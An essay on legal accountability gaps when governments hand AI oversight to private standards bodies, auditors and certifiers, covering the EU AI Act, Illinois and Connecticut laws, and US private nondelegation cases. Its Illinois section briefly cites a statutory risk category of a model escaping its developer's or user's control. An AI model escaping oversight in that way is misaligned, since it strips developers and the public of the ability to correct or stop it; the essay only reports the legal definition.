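# Accountability gaps when governments delegate AI oversight to private standards bodies

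## What AI oversight do governments hand to outside bodies?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) give part of the work to organisations outside the state. Committees of engineers, many of whom work for companies, write the technical standards that turn a law's broad duties into testable requirements. Audit firms examine developers' safety practices, and certification companies decide whether a product meets the law. European product law has relied on this arrangement since the mid-1980s for many goods, including toys and medical devices. In the United States, a private board writes the accounting rules that private auditors apply to listed companies. Defenders of the arrangement point out that outside bodies often know the technology better than a ministry, and that industry, rather than the taxpayer, pays most of the cost.

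Constitutional rights and human rights mainly bind the state, which makes it harder to challenge decisions by outside bodies. If a ministry refuses a licence, the applicant can usually seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful. If a private company refuses a certificate that the law requires for sale, the damage can be the same, but the applicant may only have a claim under a contract. People affected by the finished system later, such as patients or job applicants, may have no claim against the certifier at all. Some proposals would give inspection or licensing to an organisation created by treaty, and such organisations usually have immunity from suit in national courts. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can test these bodies' decisions against constitutional or human rights, and if so, who and where.

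### Rule, judgment, consequence

Overseeing a program that ranks job applicants, for example, requires three powers. The first is writing the rule, which includes deciding how large a gap in error rates between men and women is too large. The second is judging whether the program complies, and the third is imposing a consequence, such as a fine or a ban on sale.

Legislators hand over the power to write standards and judge compliance far more readily than the power to fine, so looking only at who can punish would miss most of the power they delegate. These powers overlap in practice. Where a law forbids selling a product without a certificate, a private certifier can keep the product off the market by refusing to issue one. A committee can also settle most of a certifier's judgments in advance by writing a detailed standard for the certifier to follow.

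Several kinds of organisation receive these powers. Standards bodies write technical standards by agreement among their members. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does this worldwide, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe, with CENELEC covering electrical technology. Their members are national standards institutes, which send delegates from industry, universities and, less often, consumer groups. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a European Union (EU) state has designated to assess products against EU law. Some American states now have a similar arrangement, in which the state approves a private "independent verification organization" to check AI systems against agreed safety measures. Developers can also hire ordinary auditors, which need no such status. Often another organisation accredits auditors and certifiers, meaning it formally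 finds them competent to do their work. No treaty organisation has power to inspect or license AI systems, but advocates of creating one often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, as a model.

### Accountability gaps and the people who meet them

An accountability gap exists when a decision made under a public oversight scheme affects someone's rights, but that person cannot have a court or equivalent body test it against constitutional or human-rights law. This deliberately narrow definition excludes audits that companies buy for their own reasons, outside any public scheme. It also excludes poor oversight as such, because an honest and expert auditor can leave an accountability gap, and a public agency can do its job badly even if a court can review all its decisions.

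The last words of the definition, "at that person's request", exclude remedies that only a regulator can start. A regulator's power to strike an auditor off a list may keep auditors careful, but a person harmed by a bad audit cannot make the regulator use it. A claim against somebody else does not close the gap either. If a rejected applicant wins a discrimination case against the employer who used the ranking program, the court will have judged what the employer did, but the standard that treated the program's error rates as tolerable stays in place, and so does any certificate. Compensation seems an adequate remedy in a single case, but it is less adequate where thousands of employers use the same program and few of the people it rejects ever learn why.

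Whether someone can challenge an oversight decision depends as much on who they are as on what they are contesting. A developer that wants to contest a refused certificate or an unfavourable audit normally has a contract with the assessor and a decision addressed to it. It can invoke property rights, fair procedure, the freedom to run a business and, in the United States, freedom of speech. A competitor may believe that rivals on a committee wrote a standard to suit their own products, or that a certifier approved a rival too easily, but the decision is not addressed to it, and courts tend to be wary of complaints about other people's certificates. The people on whom the system is used, such as applicants, borrowers or travellers whose faces a camera matches to the wrong name, have the most basic rights at stake, including equality, privacy and occasionally liberty, but they usually don't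 know that a standard or certificate existed. A developer may therefore be able to challenge a decision that no one else can.

### The European Union

The most elaborate scheme is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). The second is AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The "provider", who develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, training data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act states these requirements in general terms, calling for an "appropriate" level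 of accuracy, for example, without giving a figure.

Providers first decide for themselves whether a system with an Annex III use is exempt from the high-risk rules because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that decides its system is exempt must write down its reasoning, show it to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, kept the registration duty but reduced the information that providers must supply.

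Under Article 40, standards bodies define what "appropriate" means for high-risk systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request to the European standardisation organisations, CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI. Their technical committees draft a text, and the national institutes vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to publish a reference to the text in the EU's Official Journal. A standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Publishing the reference creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that anyone who follows the standard is taken to meet the legal requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise.

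Providers may prove compliance without using a harmonised standard, but they must then build the proof themselves and persuade an authority that may have only the standard to judge it against. Small firms are likely to have this choice only in theory. Whether courts can review the content of these standards is contested in EU law.

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a fallback. They carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission may adopt them only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, departed from what it asked for, or produced standards that deal insufficiently with fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable harmonised standard, with none expected within a reasonable time. When a reference to a harmonised standard covering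 the same ground does appear there, the Commission must repeal its own text, so privately written standards remain the default. The fundamental-rights condition is an express check of standards against rights, but the Commission applies it, and nothing in Article 41 lets a developer or an affected person demand that it do so.

Relying on outside bodies has already helped delay the European Union's high-risk rules. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products, but the July 2026 amendments moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU's legislators attributed the change to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and to governments' delay in setting up national authorities. Legal protections for job applicants and borrowers therefore arrive sixteen months later, partly because committees outside the state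 had not finished drafting, and applicants and borrowers had no way to hurry them.

The protections may never apply to some systems. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without any conformity assessment under the Act, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

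Article 43 of the EU AI Act governs how compliance is judged, and it gives private certifiers a limited role. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as employment, credit, education and policing, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration, and may then sell the system without any outside body examining it first. Accordingly, the only Annex III systems with codes in the EU's new list of categories for designating notified bodies are those for remote biometric identification, for sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and for emotion recognition.

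Even biometric systems do not always need a notified body. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may assess itself or go to a notified body. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must go to a notified body, and may choose any with the right designation. When the intended users are police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, takes the notified body's place. Under the Act, a public authority therefore does the assessment for some of the most coercive uses, at least where an outside assessment takes place.

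A harmonised standard lowers the cost of proving compliance, and in biometrics it also removes the duty to undergo outside assessment. Standards have a similar effect for products that contain high-risk AI. The manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in its sector's law, which then also covers the AI requirements. Some sector laws let manufacturers that have applied harmonised standards avoid third-party assessment. A manufacturer of a product containing high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. The July 2026 text adds that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to choose outside assessment. Notified bodies already designated under the sector laws may also assess the AI component if their designation procedure checked certain of the AI Act's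 conditions for such bodies, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The amendments also combined public and private roles in assessing some AI systems. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, now has sole charge of certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (a model, like those behind chatbots, that can serve many purposes) and those inside very large online platforms. If such a system is high-risk and needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which then acts "on behalf of the Commission". The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission may withdraw the task at once if the body performs badly. Because the provider pays the assessor but the assessor acts in the Commission's name, it is hard to tell whether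 its findings count as the Commission's own acts. The answer would determine which courts and rules apply to a legal claim over the assessment.

When the AI Office itself makes the decision, companies under investigation have rights of defence and access to the file, and the Court of Justice of the European Union may cancel, reduce or increase their fines. The amendments contain nothing as specific for assessments that a notified body carries out on the Commission's behalf, leaving only the Act's general requirement that an appeal procedure exist against notified bodies' decisions.

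People affected by an AI system can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the AI Office may act on complaints in its own field. National bodies that enforce equality or other fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority. Affected people have no comparable right to see the provider's assessment, and the authority decides whether to open an inquiry into their complaint.

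Developers of general-purpose models can instead rely on codes of practice, which industry and independent experts help draft and the Commission then assesses. Before July 2026 the Commission could approve such a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. EU legislators removed that power, reasoning that the codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. This removes a procedural step, but it probably also makes the codes harder to challenge, since a formal act is a much more obvious target for a lawsuit than a published opinion.

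### Illinois

The United States has no general federal statute of this kind, but states have begun to pass their own. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes the Act as broadly similar to earlier laws in California and New York, with one large difference: only Illinois requires an independent audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement on 1 January 2028.

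The audit duty falls on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that trains a general model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies affected. A firm that crosses the revenue threshold after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

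All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The scheme does not cover an Illinois resident who is defamed by a chatbot or rejected by a hiring program.

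In Illinois, the developer writes most of the rule. From 2028, it must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it defines dangerous capabilities, what thresholds it uses, how it secures its models against theft and how it handles incidents. The legislature fixed the list of topics but left the content to the developer, including how far to draw on national and international standards. The developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

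The auditor must check compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework and transparency duties. As worded, the Act does not require the auditor to examine the duties in Sections 15 and 20 to report safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the whole Act.

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, subject to three conditions: neither side may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. The Act contains no accreditation system, no state list of approved auditors and no official veto over the choice. It also does not define "financial interest". Because it expressly allows the developer to pay, an auditor that earns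 most of its income from one client would probably meet that condition, though a court could disagree.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can insist on review at its own premises, confidentiality, or limits on taking notes. The auditor must produce a signed report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains material departures, assesses internal controls, and discloses the auditor's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

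Commentators have reported that the state has no right to see the full audit report, and the text of the Act supports this. The Act gives the two state offices access on request, but "with redactions". The developer makes those redactions, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must keep the original and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The private auditor therefore sees more than the government that ordered the audit. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the public could not get the full report from the state. Legislators evidently expected that the state would sometimes have full reports, perhaps because a company hands one over or the Attorney General obtains one during a lawsuit.

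An unfavourable audit has no automatic consequences. The developer needs nobody's approval to release a model, and the auditor cannot fine anyone. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be sued for skipping the audit or failing to follow its own framework, among other grounds, and could dispute the auditor's findings in court. The Act creates no private right of action, so individuals and competitors cannot sue over a breach. Members of the public can report a safety incident to the state, which must review reports from developers but "may" review reports from everyone else.

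Federal rules could also replace the state scheme. The state's emergency management agency is to designate federal laws or guidance that match the Act's incident reporting and require equivalent independent audits. A developer that complies with those rules will count as complying in Illinois.

### Connecticut

Connecticut's legislature handed over more of the rule-writing, on a trial basis. Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), Public Act 26-15, sets up a pilot that runs from July 2027 to 30 June 2030. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations. They will check AI models against good practice for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy harms and other harms, a far wider range than the catastrophes covered in Illinois. Developers do not have to take part.

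In Connecticut, a private body applying for approval must name the risks it proposes to cover. For each risk, it must define an acceptable level and propose metrics, target levels for those metrics, and a method for checking that verified models continue to meet them. It must explain how its approach aligns, where appropriate, with guidance from bodies such as ISO or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must also describe its governance, its staff's qualifications and its policies against conflicts of interest. The private body that would check the models is therefore the first to decide, for example, what chance of leaking someone's medical records is acceptable, which is a question of value as much as of engineering.

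The state keeps some control through a memorandum of understanding, which the department must sign with each organization. The memorandum defines the scope of the programme, sets minimum auditing standards, and sets out how the organization may suspend or revoke a developer's verification. It must require the organization to send data and an annual report to the department, and to reassess a model after a material change, for instance to its training data or intended use. It must also require developers' participation in the programme to be transparent to the public, although the legislature did not specify which documents that covers. Much depends on how hard the department negotiates, and it has to run the pilot "within available appropriations", with no guarantee of new money.

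On paper, approval is easy to take away. Connecticut's Commissioner of Consumer Protection may suspend or revoke it on finding, "in the commissioner's discretion", that the organization's process is ineffective or misleading, that it has broken its memorandum, that it is not really independent, that a model it verified caused the kind of harm the programme was supposed to prevent in a way that exposes a material flaw in its methods, or that its continued participation is not in the public interest. The last ground is broad enough to cover almost anything. Section 33 provides no hearing or appeal, so an organization that loses approval would have to rely on the state's general administrative law.

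Section 33 provides no way for developers to appeal when an organization refuses or revokes their verification, for competitors to object to a rival's verification, or for people harmed by a verified model to file a complaint. The main legal use of verification is as evidence in certain private lawsuits. The section has no rule on who pays the organizations, but fees from the developers they verify seem the most likely source.

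The legislature treated much of this as unsettled. A working group must report by 1 February 2027 on many AI questions, including the laws governing independent verification organizations. It must also develop proposals for a special technology court to hear disputes about AI and data privacy, which might hear challenges to verification decisions. The Act reserves six of the group's sixteen voting seats for industries that develop or use AI or for related industries, two for labour organizations, two for small businesses, and none for consumers or people on whom AI systems are used. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 and recommend legislation.

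### New York City, and a comparison

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the previous year.

The table compares the EU, Illinois and Connecticut schemes. It lists the EU's two routes separately because they leave claimants in different positions.

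| Scheme | Who appoints the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the report | Legal effect | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, notified body (some biometric systems and some products) | An EU state designates the body; the provider usually picks one, but the Commission entrusts the task for systems under the AI Office | The provider | The provider and public authorities; no general duty to publish the assessment | The provider may not sell without a certificate | The Act requires an appeal procedure against the body's decisions |
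| EU, self-assessment (most Annex III uses) | Nobody; the provider judges itself | The provider | The provider; authorities on request | The provider may sell, with a presumption of conformity if it followed harmonised standards | No outside decision to appeal; affected persons can complain to a market surveillance authority |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The public and the state, with the developer's redactions | None on the right to release a model; the Attorney General may sue for penalties | None against the auditor's findings; a court hears any penalty case |
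| Connecticut, July 2027 to June 2030 | The state approves up to five organizations; developers join by choice | No rule in Section 33 | The state receives data and an annual report; developers must take part transparently | Evidence in some private lawsuits | None in Section 33 |

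## May an American government give a private body power over AI developers?

American courts mainly ask whether the government or the private body is in charge. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, government may not give a private party unsupervised governmental power. A private body may help a federal agency, for instance by proposing rules or gathering information, as long as the agency can overrule it. A developer that objected to a private AI auditor with federal powers would have to argue from the leading cases, which concern coal, telephone charges and horse racing.

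### From coal mines to telephone charges

In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the largest coal producers negotiate minimum wages and maximum hours with the mine workers in their districts, and bound smaller producers to the results. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private businesses whose interests often ran against those of the competitors they were regulating. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the Court found a violation of the smaller producers' right to due process, the guarantee that government will not take life, liberty or property without fair procedure. The Court objected mainly to the private businesses' self-interest, which leaves room to argue that a disinterested private body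 could hold the same power.

Congress amended the law, and the Court upheld part of the new version in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940). Boards of coal producers now proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. The producers had as large a stake in the price as before, but the Court accepted the arrangement because the commission made the final decision. The boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance", and courts still use that phrase as the test for such arrangements.

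The Court applied that test again in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that keeps services affordable across the United States. Each quarter a private nonprofit company estimates the fund's expenses and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the rate they pay. The challengers said that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the estimates, and its rules did treat a proposed rate as approved if the FCC did nothing for fourteen days. The Court answered that it was enough that the company's recommendations needed the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

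So an AI agency could apparently satisfy the doctrine by approving every finding an auditor sent it. But the ruling may not extend that far, because the FCC also appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could redo its work from scratch, and the Court remarked that the company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". Deciding whether a model's safeguards against misuse are adequate takes far more judgment than estimating revenue, so a court could treat an AI auditor as a policymaker and examine the agency's control over it more closely.

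### The horse-racing regulator

The fullest test of the doctrine involves a private body with much greater powers, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. In the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, Congress recognised this nonprofit corporation as the national regulator of thoroughbred racing, which the states had regulated separately. Its racetrack safety programme began in July 2022 and its anti-doping programme in May 2023, according to *Off to the Races*, a note by the law firm FBT Gibbons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mostly handles consumer protection and competition, oversees the Authority.

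The Authority drafts the rules on doping, medication and track safety, and the FTC has 60 days to approve or reject each one. The Authority can also issue subpoenas, carry out searches, impose fines and suspensions, and sue in federal court to stop violations. For doping and medication it must act through a second private organisation, now the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, which investigates, brings charges and judges the cases. Racehorse owners and trainers must agree in advance to cooperate with this system. Anyone the Authority punishes can ask an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases for an agency, to decide the case afresh, and can then ask the FTC to do the same. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC puts it on hold.

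By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, gave the example of a veterinarian who left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer, which private investigators searched two weeks after the ban began. The veterinarian had bought the substance long before the ban and never tried to use it on a horse, but was fined $5,000 and barred from practice for 14 months. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

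Associations of owners and trainers sued, and at first their challenge to the rule-writing was the most successful. Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about which horseshoes were allowed in races, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Authority still writes the first draft of every rule, but both the Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, have accepted the amended system.

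Courts have disagreed over the enforcement powers. A split panel of the Eighth Circuit upheld them in *Bill Walmsley v. FTC* (Colloton, 2024), two months after the Fifth Circuit had struck them down. The Supreme Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's ruling in October 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*, 2024). In June 2025 it told all three appeals courts to reconsider in light of Consumers' Research, and the first two to do so reached opposite results.

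In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, decided in December 2025, the Sixth Circuit upheld the Act, relying on the FTC's power to reconsider any sanction the Authority imposes. The court also thought the FTC could tighten its control by writing new rules, for example by limiting searches or requiring the Authority to get permission before each enforcement action. Oklahoma and its allies challenged the Act as a whole rather than a particular penalty, so they had to show that it could never be validly used. An ordinary disciplinary case with FTC review was a valid use, which was enough to defeat their claim.

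Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit in June 2026, applied the same test of subordination and found that the Authority failed it. Investigating, searching, fining and suing are executive powers, and the Act lets the Authority do all four without asking the FTC. By the time the FTC reviews a fine, the Authority has searched the premises, brought the charge and decided the case. If the accused settles, the FTC may never decide the case. The Act also gives the FTC no role before or after the Authority sues for an injunction, a court order to stop a violation. In Duncan's comparison, private car enthusiasts whom a city lets stop and ticket speeding drivers are enforcing the speed limit, even if the police review the fines.

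The Fifth Circuit also rejected the idea that the FTC could fix the problem by writing rules, because Congress had divided the work between the FTC and the private bodies, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute. In the same Act's section on deceptive horse sales, Congress allowed the Authority only to "recommend" that the FTC take action, so Congress evidently knew how to put the FTC in charge.

Consumers' Research supports both sides. The Court stressed that the private company's estimates had no legal or practical effect until the agency accepted them, which is not true of the Authority's subpoenas. But the Court was satisfied by the agency's power to reject those estimates even though the agency seldom used it, and the FTC's power to overturn fines looks similar. The Fifth Circuit's argument is strongest on lawsuits and searches, where the Act gives the FTC no equivalent power. The question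 is closer for fines, and a rule suspending every fine during an appeal would probably remove much of the difficulty.

### FINRA and the timing of review

In its defence, the Authority compared itself to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Courts have upheld that arrangement for decades, and Congress modelled the horse-racing law on it. Duncan found the resemblance too weak to help the Authority. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, enforce FINRA's rules, remove its directors for cause and withdraw its status as a regulator, while the FTC has no equivalent powers over the Authority's work. Duncan also read the older FINRA cases as being about its rule-writing rather than its enforcement, and did not decide whether FINRA itself is constitutional.

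The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had already questioned part of FINRA's enforcement power. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage, of breaking an order to stop certain practices and tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion would have closed the business at once, before the SEC could review the case. The court held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that expulsion before SEC review violated the private nondelegation doctrine. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting review had run out. The court refused to halt FINRA's hearing, however, because Alpine had not shown that taking part would do it irreparable harm. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have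 stopped the whole proceeding.

The D.C. Circuit looked at what later review could undo. FINRA's rules suspend most fines while the SEC considers an appeal, but not expulsions. The court's approach is narrower than the Fifth Circuit's because a private body could still investigate and charge people, and would have to wait for government review only before imposing a penalty that might destroy a business.

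Both disputes about the horse-racing Authority have gone to the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and its allies filed their petition on 15 May, and the other side had until 28 August to respond, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The federal government asked the justices to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling, arguing that the judges had misread both the doctrine and the FTC's powers. The petitions were pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until the justices decide the question, the answer depends on which court hears the case. Most large AI developers have their headquarters in California, outside the territory of all the courts discussed here. However, a developer or trade association with a presence in Texas could try to sue there.

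### Challenging what the agency approved

Agency approval can satisfy the constitutional test, and it also gives challengers a more ordinary way to sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal judges can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning roughly that the agency lacked a reasoned basis for it. Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026) reports that the companies behind the Kentucky Derby and the Belmont Stakes won such a case in April. The Authority had calculated its annual fees from the total prize money in each state, and a federal court in Kentucky held this method unlawful. The Act applied because the FTC, a federal agency, had given the Authority's formula legal force by approving it.

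The racetracks only had to show that one decision was unreasonable, which is closer to what most people with a grievance want than proving that Congress had given away too much power. An AI developer could challenge a privately written safety standard the same way if a federal agency had adopted it. This would work less well against an auditor's finding about a single model, because there may be no agency decision to challenge unless the law requires the agency to act on each finding.

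### Is there a separate rule for private bodies?

Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023) that the Constitution has no special rule against delegating power to private bodies. He says Congress may give anyone, whether an agency or a company, discretion under a statute if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a general policy with limits, to guide how they use it. He reads Carter Coal as a case about biased regulators, a problem for the Due Process Clause. Adkins upheld a scheme with close government supervision, but in his view that does not prove every lawful scheme needs it.

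On this view, Congress could give an impartial AI auditor clear standards and real power without placing it under an agency, unless another part of the Constitution forbade it. An auditor controlled by its subjects' competitors would still face constitutional problems. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson expressed similar scepticism about the doctrine in a separate opinion in Consumers' Research. But the majority applied the subordination test, which lower courts treat as binding, so for now Volokh's argument is more useful before the Supreme Court than before a trial judge.

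One of those other parts is the Appointments Clause. It requires the President to appoint the "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, the courts or heads of departments appoint less senior ones. Officers hold continuing positions established by law and use significant federal authority. The clause makes those who carry out the law answerable to elected politicians. In June 2026, the Supreme Court made that accountability more direct by striking down most of the limits protecting regulatory agencies' independence, as Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*.

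Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racetrack company, argued that the Authority's directors use federal power but were not appointed as the clause requires. The Authority's own nominating committee picks them. Duncan rejected the argument because the Authority is private under a test from Lebron, a 1995 case about the rail company Amtrak. The same test helps decide which bodies must respect constitutional rights. The Authority incorporated in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the Act, and the government appoints none of its directors. Gulf Coast replied that Congress could then avoid the clause by handing all executive power to a private company. Duncan answered that the private nondelegation doctrine prevents this. If Volokh is right that the doctrine does not exist, that answer fails and Gulf Coast's objection becomes much harder to dismiss.

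Gulf Coast has taken the point to the Supreme Court. In September 2026, Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks petitions, estimated that the justices had a 28% chance of hearing the case, against about 4% for the average paid petition. The argument also has support outside racing. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026), published on 3 December by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that the directors of such a body must be appointed in the same way as federal officers.

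For AI, the Appointments Clause matters most if Congress sets up a single permanent body to license models. It matters less for an audit firm that a developer hires for one year, which probably holds no continuing position established by law. A body with wrongly appointed directors could start again once a proper authority had appointed them, whereas a body that loses a nondelegation case loses the challenged power until Congress changes the law.

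### Limits on the states

Illinois and Connecticut, whose laws use private auditors and verifiers, do not have to defend those laws on these grounds. The rules that divide power between Congress, the President and the federal courts do not bind states, and the Appointments Clause covers only federal officers. A state scheme has to satisfy the state's own constitution and the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to provide due process.

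State courts are often stricter than federal courts about giving power to private bodies. The best-known test comes from Texas, where the legislature let a foundation of cotton growers run a campaign against the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton, and charge growers for it. Growers challenged the charges in Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen (1997). The Texas Supreme Court asked whether the state could meaningfully review the foundation's actions, whether the people affected had a voice in its decisions, and whether it only made rules or also applied them to individuals. It also asked whether the foundation had financial conflicts of interest or power over criminal penalties, and how narrow the delegation was in time and subject. The last two factors were whether the foundation had special expertise and whether the legislature had given it adequate standards to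 follow. The court found that the factors weighed against the foundation and held the delegation unconstitutional.

Under these eight questions, an AI auditor that only reports would probably do well, because it provides expertise without making decisions. A private body that chose its own acceptable level of risk and then ruled on individual developers would do badly, even if its staff were excellent. The question about representation is unusual because it concerns more than the relationship between the private body and its supervisor. In *Lewellen* the people affected were the growers who paid, but a court could extend the idea to people evaluated by an AI system.

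A Pennsylvania case shows that people other than regulated businesses can win a challenge to this kind of delegation. State law told doctors to measure injured workers' disabilities by the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. Under a newer edition, a doctor rated Mary Ann Protz's impairment at 10%, which would have limited her payments for a knee injury at work. In Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the legislature had let the association change the legal standard at will. The legislature then passed a new law that named a particular edition. If a state with similar case law required an AI system to meet the latest version of an ISO standard, a person who lost public benefits under that standard could make the same argument. Protz's argument was easier to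 make because the guide determined her own entitlement, and few AI standards will do that so directly.

Federal due process protects people against regulators with a stake in the outcome. In Gibson v. Berryhill (1973), independent optometrists controlled an Alabama board that was trying to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for a large company. The Supreme Court agreed that the board's members had too great a financial stake to judge the case, since they stood to gain their rivals' customers. A verification body run by some AI developers would face the same objection if it ruled on other developers.

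Suspicion of bias alone is unlikely to be enough. The owners and trainers in the horse-racing case also claimed that their regulators were biased, and Duncan rejected the claim. The Act bars people with financial interests in the horses from the Authority's board, and the challengers' only evidence of adverse interests was the biographies of board and committee members. Competitors can also sue under federal antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court decided a case about North Carolina dentists who had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. It held that a state board run by active members of a trade is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

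### Three AI auditors

Suppose Congress required developers of the most capable AI models to undergo a yearly audit by a private body, and consider three versions of the law.

In one version, the auditor only examines a model and sends its findings to a federal agency, which decides whether to act. This law would very likely survive a court challenge because the auditor's role is advisory, much like that of the private company in Consumers' Research. The developer's best argument would be that the auditor exercises executive power if it can demand documents or enter offices on its own authority. The Fifth Circuit might agree, even if the auditor never punished anyone. Congress could avoid this problem by having the agency issue the demands.

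In another version, the agency must adopt whatever the auditor finds. That agency would be in the same position as the FTC when it could not question the rule on horseshoes, so this law would probably fail. Its defenders could cite Currin v. Wallace (1939), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that made federal tobacco inspection compulsory in a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted there agreed. The Court accepted the vote as a condition that Congress had placed on its own law. But those growers were voting on whether to accept a federal programme, while the auditor would be judging whether a particular company had complied. Congress could fix this by changing "must adopt" to "may adopt, reject or modify". After Consumers' Research, the agency might then accept every finding without independent study, and the audits would go on much as before.

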